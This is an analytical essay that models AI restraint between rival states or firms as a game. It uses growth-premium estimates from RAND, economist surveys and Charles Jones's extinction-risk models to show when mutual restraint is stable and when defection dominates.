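# The growth premium from AI and the game of mutual restraint: when holding back is stable and when defection dominates

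## How a growth premium turns restraint into different games

Advanced AI may let the economy that adopts it grow faster, but it may also cause disasters that reach well beyond the country or company that built it. Restraint means deliberately not developing or deploying an AI capability, or doing so more slowly than one could. An actor that restrains gives up some income for some safety, and its rivals share in that safety. The growth premium measures the lost income as the extra annual growth the actor would gain by adopting advanced AI instead of holding back. If a country would grow by 2 per cent a year while restraining and by 3 per cent after adopting, its premium is one percentage point.

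People disagree about whether two rivals in AI could both hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides must race even though both lose by it. The size of the growth premium helps determine which game two rivals are in.

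### Four payoffs and the games they make

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, two identical states or firms each decide at the same moment whether to adopt or restrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lists the usual names for the four possible payoffs. If both restrain, each receives the reward (R). If only one adopts, it receives the temptation (T) and the other receives the sucker's payoff (S). If both adopt, each receives the punishment (P).

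An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. One choice strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. With these definitions, the ranking of the four payoffs is enough to tell the main games apart.

| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | What follows if the game happens once |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Adopting dominates, so both adopt, though each would prefer that both restrain |
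| Assurance game (also stag hunt or trust dilemma) | R, T, P, S | Two equilibria: both restrain, or both adopt |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Adopting dominates, and both prefer the result to mutual restraint |

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the first two of these games to states. He starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter likes venison best, but a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to run after one himself. States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Nor can a government bind its successors, so its promise of restraint is little guarantee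 of what the next government will do. These problems are worse in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state then has not only a defensive incentive to defect, since it fears being exploited, but also what Jervis calls an offensive incentive, since it gains by exploiting a cooperative rival.

Jervis also found a case of officials ranking such payoffs on paper. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, given that Russia might build one. If only Britain built, it gained a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the railways cancelled each other out and Britain wasted its money. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, for which the payoff is R. Jervis describes this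 omission as "strongly biasing the analysis".

### A reference game with the premium in it

The following game is the author's own illustration. It is the simplest one that contains a growth premium, a shared risk and a loss from falling behind, and nobody has measured its numbers. Adopting brings a private gain b, which rises with the growth premium. A rival's adoption costs the other side k, through lost markets or a weaker military position. The shared catastrophe cost, meaning the expected loss from an AI disaster that falls on both sides whoever caused it, is c1 if one side adopts and c2 if both do. Mutual restraint pays 0, which only fixes the scale. The payoffs are then:

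- R = 0
- T = b − c1
- S = −k − c1
- P = b − k − c2

Three comparisons determine which game this is. The first assumes that the rival restrains. Adopting then yields b − c1 and restraining yields 0, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as the private gain, b, is below c1, the full risk that a lone adopter creates. The offensive incentive appears when b exceeds c1.

Now suppose the rival adopts. Restraining yields a payoff of −k − c1, and adopting yields b − k − c2. The k cancels, so adopting is the better reply when b exceeds c2 − c1. The rival has already exposed everyone to c1, so this threshold counts only the risk that a second adopter adds. If that added risk is small, even a small gain makes adopting the better reply.

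Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual adoption when b is below k + c2. Above that threshold, both prefer mutual adoption, so they have no common interest in restraint.

Take c1 = 10, c2 = 12 and k = 8. The thresholds fall at 2, 10 and 20.

| Private gain b | Game | Example | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Restraint dominates | b = 1 | −9 | 0 | −19 | −18 |
| 2 to 10 | Assurance game | b = 5 | −5 | 0 | −15 | −18 |
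| 10 to 20 | Prisoner's dilemma | b = 15 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −18 |
| Above 20 | Deadlock | b = 25 | 15 | 0 | 5 | −18 |

So defection starts to dominate at b = 10, where the gain equals the risk created by a single adopter. Below that value, a side that trusts its rival has no wish to cheat, and Jervis's remedy of inspection can largely sustain an agreement, since each side mainly needs to see that the other is complying. Above it, even perfect inspection would only confirm to each side that now is a good time to defect. For an agreement to hold there, something has to change the payoffs, or the two sides have to meet repeatedly, so that cheating today means losing cooperation later.

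Two states racing to adopt AI behave the same way whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as at b = 15, or in deadlock (the bottom row of the table), as at b = 25. A treaty could help them only in the prisoner's dilemma, because in deadlock they are already getting what they want. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Oye adds that cooperation may show only that nobody stood to gain from defecting, a situation he calls harmony.

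### How much trust the assurance game needs

Between 2 and 10 the game has two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. What a side should do depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain. Setting the expected payoffs of the two choices equal gives the least probability of restraint by the rival that makes restraint worthwhile:

q = (b − (c2 − c1)) / (2 × c1 − c2)

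With the numbers above, this is (b − 2) / 8. At b = 3, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 12.5 per cent chance that its rival will. The required chance rises to 37.5 per cent at b = 5 and 87.5 per cent at b = 9. The premium weakens restraint long before defection dominates, because each extra unit of gain raises the confidence that each side must have in the other. At b = 10, no amount of confidence is enough.

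Game theorists often mark the midpoint of this scale. In a symmetric game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one each side should play if it thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's condition for defection to be risk-dominant is T + P > R + S. In the reference game, k and c1 cancel and the condition becomes b > c2/2, or b > 6 in the worked case. At b = 8, a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to adopt or restrain expects −7 from adopting and −9 from restraining, so it should adopt, even though both sides would be best off if both restrained.

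The midpoint comes from risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988 but ranked below another, under which players choose the equilibrium that is better for everybody. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) doubt that people can rely on the better equilibrium. In their example, you can take a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if both accept, yet many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk it over. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which players frequently missed the better equilibrium. The midpoint has firmer support when each player sees the payoffs with a slight error. For two-player games of this kind, van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) proves that play must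 follow risk dominance as the error shrinks towards zero.

This qualifies Oye's claim that in a game played once, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their sizes. The order is enough to determine which outcomes are equilibria, but not which of two equilibria a side should choose when it is unsure of its rival. The payoffs have the same ranking at b = 5 and b = 8, yet that side should make opposite choices in the two cases.

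The midpoint result also holds only for two players. For larger groups, criteria for choosing an equilibrium generally give different answers. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance, if the joint effort succeeds only when everyone takes part, even a tiny safe payoff makes staying out risk-dominant once the group is large enough. This matters more for firms than for two states, since several companies can build advanced AI and one that refuses to hold back may spoil the restraint of all the others.

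### The cost of falling behind, and the route to chicken

In the reference game, k does not affect either side's choice. It enters only the last comparison, where a larger k makes mutual adoption worse and so widens the range of premiums over which the two sides share an interest in restraint. It seems wrong that k doesn't affect choices, given Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

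The disagreement comes from the reference game's assumption that a rival's adoption subtracts k from a side's payoff whether or not that side adopts too. This suits a harm such as lost export markets, if one's own adoption doesn't win them back. It suits military vulnerability badly, because a state usually arms to stop being vulnerable. If adopting cancels k completely, so that P = b − c2, mutual adoption is an equilibrium once b exceeds c2 − c1 − k. That is −6 in the worked case, so any positive premium is enough. The range in which restraint dominates disappears, and the game is an assurance game for b between 0 and 10. Adopting becomes risk-dominant at b = 2 instead of 6, and deadlock begins at 12 instead of 20. Because the offensive threshold stays at 10, fear of falling behind cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it makes the assurance game much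 more fragile.

Jervis uses the debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb to show how much this one payoff can matter. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. A state that can safely be second can wait to see what its rival does before choosing.

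The worked case also assumes that the second adopter adds less risk than the first (2 against 10), which is reasonable if one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. In the extreme case, where the first adopter determines the outcome for everyone, c2 equals c1 and any positive gain makes mutual adoption an equilibrium. But much of the danger might come from rivalry, because two adopters hurry each other and have less time to test their systems than a lone adopter would.

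If the second adopter adds more risk than the first, c2 − c1 is larger than c1 and the two lower thresholds swap order. With c1 = 10, c2 = 25 and k = 8, restraint dominates below b = 10. Between 10 and 15, each side wants to adopt if its rival restrains and to restrain if its rival adopts, so the game is chicken instead of an assurance game. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 15 and 33, and deadlock above 33.

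Jervis writes that a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side already wants to exploit the other, becomes chicken when the costs are high enough to make mutual defection the last choice of both sides. Mutual defection being the worst outcome is not enough by itself to make a game chicken. In the first worked case, mutual adoption is also the worst result when b is below 2, but restraint dominates because adopting alone doesn't pay either. Where adopting alone does pay, mutual restraint is no longer stable, and reassurance stops working because a state that convinces its rival it will restrain gives the rival a reason to adopt. Each side then has reason to look unwilling to back down, and Jervis lists familiar tactics for this, including commitment and pretending not to understand the situation.

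### Why the premium is not the payoff

The growth premium is a rate, in percentage points a year, but b in the reference game is a total and has to be in the same unit as the chance of a catastrophe. There is no fixed factor for converting the growth premium into b.

Some of the advantage may never become a gain. Jervis observes that having more arms than a rival is worth little to a state that cannot turn them into a political advantage, or that doesn't much want what the advantage would bring. Other states' reactions also reduce a real gain. After 1871, Bismarck wanted to keep things as they were, but his earlier aggressions had left other powers so mistrustful that he had trouble getting their help. A state that grew quickly by breaking an understanding on AI could lose trust and help in the same way, so b should be measured net of that loss.

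Concern about relative position, by contrast, makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a state cares both about its own income, which rises by g if it adopts, and about being ahead. It gains an extra w if it is the only adopter and loses w if it is the only one to restrain; if both adopt, the two effects cancel. This is the reference game with b = g + w and k = w. If w is 8 and the risks are the same as before, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only while g is below 2, but both states prefer it to mutual adoption until g reaches 12. Between those values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A modest premium is therefore enough to make rivals defect, even though it would leave two states indifferent to relative position in an assurance game.

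Valuing growth is also difficult. If one unit is 1 per cent of the present value of a country's future income, c1 = 10 could represent a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. This treats a guaranteed 10 per cent increase in income as fair compensation for a one-in-ten chance of ruin, a trade few people would take. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk growth is worth, but the simple conversion is still enough to show the effect of duration.

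Discount future income at a rate three points above ordinary growth, and assume that an adopter keeps its higher level of income for good after the extra growth stops. If the premium is p, the gap in discounting is d and the premium lasts for D years, the gain as a share of present value is:

p / (d − p) × (1 − e^(−(d − p) × D))

For a premium of one point (p = 0.01, d = 0.03) the first worked case then gives a different game at almost every duration:

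| How long a one-point premium lasts | b | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | Restraint dominates |
| 5 years | 4.8 | Assurance game, restraint risk-dominant |
| 10 years | 9.1 | Assurance game, adoption risk-dominant |
| 20 years | 16.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 years | 22.6 | Deadlock |

The size of the premium alone is therefore not enough to identify the game. RAND, an American research organisation, has published estimates that bear on both the premium's size and its persistence. What happens after the gap closes matters as much as when it closes. The table assumes that a country that held back never catches up. If it could adopt after ten years and catch up at once, the early adopter would gain only the extra income from those ten years. The early adopter's b would then be about 1.3 instead of 9.1, and restraint would dominate.

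## RAND's estimates of how large the premium is and whether it lasts

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma estimates the premium by comparing two futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work without supervision at least as well as people do, and they can multiply. Restraint here means using AI but refusing autonomous agents, so the premium is the growth that agents would add beyond what tools would.

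### The model and its results

Both worlds start with the same output, capital, population and technology. In Tool World, output (Y) depends on machines and buildings (K), technology (A) and human workers (H):

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

The number of human workers grows only as fast as the population, by 0.7 per cent a year at first and 0.5 per cent by 2045. In Agent World a number N of AI workers joins them, each doing the work of m people:

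Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + m × N))^0.65

N depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Hardware gets 15 per cent cheaper every year until it costs a hundredth of its 2025 price, so the same spending buys more AI workers each year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents per unit, which is how the model represents agents multiplying themselves. The extra workers raise output, and part of that output pays for more hardware.

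Agents speed up research too. Technology improves faster when there are more researchers, although new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A tool makes a human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, while an agent does the work of between one and twenty researchers by itself.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma gave each a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation of both worlds 1,000 times, drawing new values each time. Spending on AI hardware, for instance, ranges from 0.3 per cent of GDP, roughly the 2025 level, to 10 per cent, which would be close to a wartime effort.

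Without AI, the model economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year. AI tools raise this to 2.0 per cent, and AI agents raise it to 5.8 per cent on average, or 4.6 per cent in the median run. The premium for agents over tools is therefore 3.8 percentage points a year at the mean and 2.6 at the median.

The report's key finding on levels is that Agent World's output is about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045. Elsewhere in the report the figure is "three times" or "nearly four times", and in the results table it is 3.55. These are all averages, pulled up by a few runs with enormous growth. A steady growth premium of 2.6 percentage points would make output only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years, and a steady 3.8 points would make it about 2.1 times as large.

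Tool World grows faster in about 2 per cent of runs, when agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce, but only by about 0.1 points a year. The size of the premium depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run. The range for this number spans a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. The 3.8 points therefore depend largely on the choice of ranges, and also on the assumption that agents can replace people perfectly. Sytsma notes that studies of existing AI suggest it complements human labour instead, in which case growth in Agent World would probably be much lower.

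The premium also arrives late. In most runs, the two economies diverge only after ten to fifteen years, and the gap becomes extreme only where agents make up nearly all researchers. Where they make up less than a quarter, growth improves only slightly. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. If so, an agreement that let agents play a minor part in research would leave little reason to cheat in small steps, since the large gain comes only when agents do almost all the research. But in the runs with few AI researchers, agents were weak or expensive, so these runs are poor evidence about a country that has powerful agents and caps their number.

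### What the premium is worth

Sytsma totals this extra growth by asking how large a benefit of another kind, such as safety, Tool World would have to offer to make a planner indifferent between the two worlds. He counts income up to 2045 and discounts it at 8 per cent a year. A planner with little aversion to risk would need a benefit worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A very risk-averse planner would need only 1.2 times, because that planner gives less weight to the runs with very high growth. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest.

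These sums equal 10 to 23 per cent of the income that Tool World would earn up to 2045. In the reference game, b can be read as a percentage of future income, so it lies between 10 and 23. In the worked case, defection begins to dominate at b = 10, and the game is in deadlock at b = 23. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium across the whole range only if a lone adopter would create nearly a one-in-four chance of losing everything at the outset. If that chance is below one in ten, mutual restraint fails across the whole range.

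That test assumes a risk-neutral planner. A cautious planner would lower b because growth is uncertain, and should also raise c1 because of the risk of ruin.

Agent World includes no risk, so the risk has to come from other sources. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. He also leaves out unemployment, political backlash and explicit limits on energy. These omissions make his figure closer to an upper bound on the gain than to a forecast. The one large exception is that he stops counting in 2045. If the difference in growth continues after that, the benefit needed to justify restraint rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

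A pause costs less than permanent abstention. Letting agents start to multiply one year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP in the median run, or 5 per cent for each month. The one-year gain is about 5 per cent of Tool World's income to 2045, so a one-year lead has a b of roughly 5, which makes it an assurance game in the worked case. This comparison makes pauses look somewhat better than they are, because a year's delay may remove much less risk than giving up agents altogether.

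### How the estimate compares with other forecasts

Most forecasters expect less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The paper compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. If AI accounts for the whole difference, the premium is between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points.

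The economists also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That scenario is much closer to Agent World, yet according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026) they forecast growth of only 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025, a premium of about one point. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 per cent, so a government that answers to the other nine-tenths might value the gain at less than its share of GDP.

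Two older estimates mark the low and high ends of the range. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.10 to 0.16 points over a decade, which Sytsma cites as close to the 0.2 points that tools add in his own model. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises a review from 2023, gives about even odds that growth will reach 30 per cent a year or more this century.

The next table shows the value of b for each of these premiums, calculated with the earlier formula. The durations are illustrative assumptions, and the games are the ones from the worked case.

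| Estimate | Premium, points a year | Years it lasts | b | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 10 | 0.9 to 1.4 | Restraint dominates |
| Tools over no AI, RAND | 0.2 | 20 | 3.1 | Assurance game |
| Median survey forecast over baselines | 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 8 to 13 | Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma |
| Economists' rapid scenario | 1 | 20 | 16.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
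| Agents over tools, RAND median | 2.6 | 20 | 50 | Deadlock |
| Agents over tools, RAND mean | 3.8 | 20 | 82 | Deadlock |
| Explosive growth | 27 | 1 | 31 | Deadlock |

Serious economists have thus published forecasts that imply every kind of game, from those in which the premium does not threaten restraint to those in which restraint is hopeless. The valuation method changes the result almost as much. RAND's premium gives a b of 50 or more here but only 10 to 23 in Sytsma's own calculation, because he discounts more steeply, ignores income after 2045 and adjusts for risk. Any claim that the premium makes restraint impossible therefore depends partly on the discount rate.

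The case for explosive growth rests on labour being the one major input that an economy can't readily increase. Epoch AI argues that once AI replaces labour, workers, machines and ideas can all expand with output, and growth accelerates because better ideas make every other input more productive. In its review, Epoch AI finds many objections weak, including limits on land and energy, which it thinks would take effect too late to prevent explosive growth. It takes three more seriously: regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and difficulty in aligning AI. If alignment problems kept AI from doing a quarter of tasks, and those tasks limited progress on the rest, explosive growth might not happen.

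This last objection matters for the game because it means b and the catastrophe costs aren't independent. When people know AI is hard to control, they will deploy less of it, so the premium shrinks as the danger grows. Restraint is hardest to sustain when AI looks controllable enough to deploy everywhere but is actually hard to control.

The conversion also fails under explosive growth. After five years of growth at 27 points above normal, b passes 250, while c1 cannot exceed 100, which represents the certain loss of everything. Adopting AI would then be the better choice in the reference game even if it were certain to destroy the adopter. This is absurd, because the adopter would never collect the gain. At premiums this large, the calculation has to include directly the chance of surviving to enjoy the income.

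### Leads that fade and leads that compound

A large premium can still produce a small b if a country that held back can catch up quickly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when it could not. The report distinguishes a temporary lead from a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's gains feed further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. Past leads have usually been temporary. In an essay about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma recalls that Britain lost its dominance in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors.

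The model follows two blocs that both use AI able to replace human workers. One of them starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. The model then tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), deployment of AI across the economy (z), hardware (h), other capital, and income (y). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity. Once the initial advantage has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

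- change in x = λx × x + β × z
- change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)
- change in h = λh × h + μ × y

When λ is negative, a gap closes by itself as the follower imitates the leader. At λx = −0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. The other terms counteract this. Deployment improves technology through experience (β), better technology encourages wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants to deploy, in which case h also replaces z in the first equation. The capital gap follows the income gap and amplifies it. If capital adjusts slowly, divergence generally takes longer but still happens.

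With plentiful hardware and fast-moving capital, a lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close by about 20 per cent a year on their own, so the product of the two λs is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. In one of Sytsma's examples they are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81 and the lead compounds, even though each gap would close on its own. He calls this loop a development flywheel.

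Scarce hardware can stop such a loop. In another of his examples, all the gaps close at about 15 per cent a year, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would compound, because β × ρ is 0.08 and the product of the λs is only 0.0225. When hardware is scarce, the lead fades if λx × (λh − μ) exceeds β × μ, as it does here (0.015 against 0.01). But if the leader reinvests twice as heavily (μ = 0.1), the figures become 0.0075 and 0.02, and the lead compounds again. The shortage then protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford enough of the scarce hardware to catch up.

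The remaining route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The model represents this as a positive λx, so the technology gap widens by itself.

Of 4,000 simulation runs, about a fifth converged. About half reached a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 points a year faster than the follower. In the rest, the gap was technically widening, but the leader was only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. The hundredfold cases had these drivers:

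| Driver | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 | Under 1% |

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not real-world odds. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means five in eight draws assume an intelligence explosion from the start. He derived the upper limit from published estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress and from his own assumptions about how much of the speed-up a leader could keep. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, more than half converged, and only 82, or about one in eighteen, reached the hundredfold gap. For a reader who doubts that AI will speed up its own development, the same simulations suggest that most leads fade.

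Longer head starts widened the gaps between the blocs but hardly changed how often they converged. With fast-moving capital, the share of outcomes with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after two years, while the share that converged stayed near 20 per cent. A country that holds back gives its rival a longer head start, but where leads fade, it can still catch up even from far behind.

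Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Strong denial, meaning tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips and their supply chains, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. Limiting the leader's foreign markets, a milder policy, did much worse in both. Acting before the gap reached five times helped most against an explosion, where early strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold outcomes. Sytsma concludes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that weak early action works better than strong late action. The simulations support this less clearly for leads built on hardware and deployment, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

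In the reference game, a temporary lead keeps both b and k small, while a compounding lead keeps b high and makes k grow with every year of delay. A bloc that adopts alongside its rival prevents most of the gap from opening, so the relevant version of the game is the one in which adopting cancels k. In that version, adopting becomes risk-dominant once b exceeds (c2 − k)/2. If c2 and k are both 12, the threshold is zero, and any positive b makes adopting risk-dominant.

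A hundredfold gap in income is not enough to determine k, however. The model includes income ratios but not military or geopolitical power. If the follower grew as it would have anyway and cared only about its own income, k would be zero even as the leader raced ahead. The gap hurts the follower if the leader uses its wealth to take markets or build weapons, or if the follower minds being behind.

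## Jones's model of how much risk growth is worth

The calculations so far treat every extra unit of income as equally valuable, which is how b could rise above the worst possible loss. In practice, extra income matters less to people the richer they are. The economist Charles Jones accounts for this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published the next year. He considers a single decision-maker who weighs faster growth against a chance of human extinction.

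### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's first model, society uses advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, from c0 to c0 × e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a hazard δ, the chance that everybody dies, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the higher amount for ever. The decision-maker chooses T to maximise:

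e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

Here u(c) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero. Another year of AI is worth having as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The term u′(c) is marginal utility, the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. This value rises as people get richer, and the decision-maker should stop when it reaches g/δ. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a hazard of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10.

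How soon v(c) gets from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function in which the number γ sets that speed:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit, but when γ is above 1, it can never exceed ū. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, matching the American value of life requires ū = 7. Wellbeing today is then 6, and infinite consumption would only raise it to 7.

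Jones's results for 10 per cent growth are:

| γ | Years of AI use, hazard 1% | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of AI use, hazard 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At γ = 1, the decision-maker accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, but at γ = 2 the acceptable risk drops to 4 per cent. The last column is zero throughout because a 2 per cent hazard lowers g/δ to 5, which is less than the value of life, already 6. Jones says he made up both hazards, so the table is evidence of how the answer changes with the assumptions, not of how long anyone should run AI.

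### Why infinite growth adds little

His second model is closer to the choice in the reference game. Society decides once whether to adopt. Adopting carries a single, immediate chance of extinction, and survivors then enjoy 10 per cent growth for ever instead of 2 per cent. The largest acceptable risk is:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is the sum of all future wellbeing, discounted at 1 per cent a year on top of a 1 per cent mortality rate. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and a case where AI halves mortality and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

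| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption raises the risk worth taking by only about two percentage points. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for a singularity. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that a large economics literature uses values above 1.

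Lower mortality has a much larger effect than higher consumption because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who is already rich still gains from living another century. If AI only raises consumption, a decision-maker who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, because more is at stake. Lower mortality reverses this. In one of Jones's examples, where AI also halves mortality, a patient decision-maker accepts a 90 per cent risk.

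The halving of mortality and Jones's treatment of extinction are both assumptions, though. He counts a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and derives a condition for the best share of income, s, to spend on safety:

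s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness means the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more. Jones suggests that effectiveness is at least 0.01, that the risk is about 1 per cent and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent of GDP.

The full model gives larger numbers. Its baseline has a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the average is 8.1 per cent of GDP, although in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce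 it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. None of these figures gives weight to future generations.

Safety spending can make restraint less stable. In the reference game it lowers c1, the risk from a lone adopter. If c1 falls from 10 to 6.7, a state with b = 8 gains a reason to cheat, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, though the possible losses are smaller. Each state's spending also protects its rival, so each has a reason to leave the spending to the other. Jones makes a similar point about AI companies, whose choices bring large harms and benefits to outsiders. He thinks the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

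### The acceptable risk as the private gain

Jones's δ* can replace the rough conversion from growth to b. In the reference game, a state gains by adopting alone when b exceeds c1. If c1 is the percentage chance that a lone adopter destroys everyone, then b is the largest such chance a state would accept in return for its growth. Because b can't exceed 100, explosive growth no longer produces the absurd values it did earlier.

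The next table applies Jones's formula to a range of permanent premiums over 2 per cent growth. The author calculated the intermediate values.

| Premium, points a year | b at γ = 1.01 | b at γ = 2 | b at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.6 (RAND median) | 15.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 3.8 (RAND mean) | 20.7 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 28 | 63.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Infinite | 93.4 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

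When income was valued at a constant rate, RAND's two premiums were worth 50 and 82, well within the deadlock range. At γ = 2 they are worth about 3 and 4, which makes the worked case (c1 = 10, c2 = 12) an assurance game. No premium can turn it into a prisoner's dilemma, because b cannot exceed 7.1. A state therefore has little more reason to adopt for explosive growth than for fast growth, if it cares about its own people's consumption and γ is 2 or more. Restraint still depends on trust. If a rival's adoption lowers a state's payoff by k whether or not the state adopts too, adopting becomes risk-dominant at b = 6, a premium of about 20 points. If adopting cancels that loss, which is 8 in the worked case, adopting becomes risk-dominant at b = 2, a premium of about 1.4 points.

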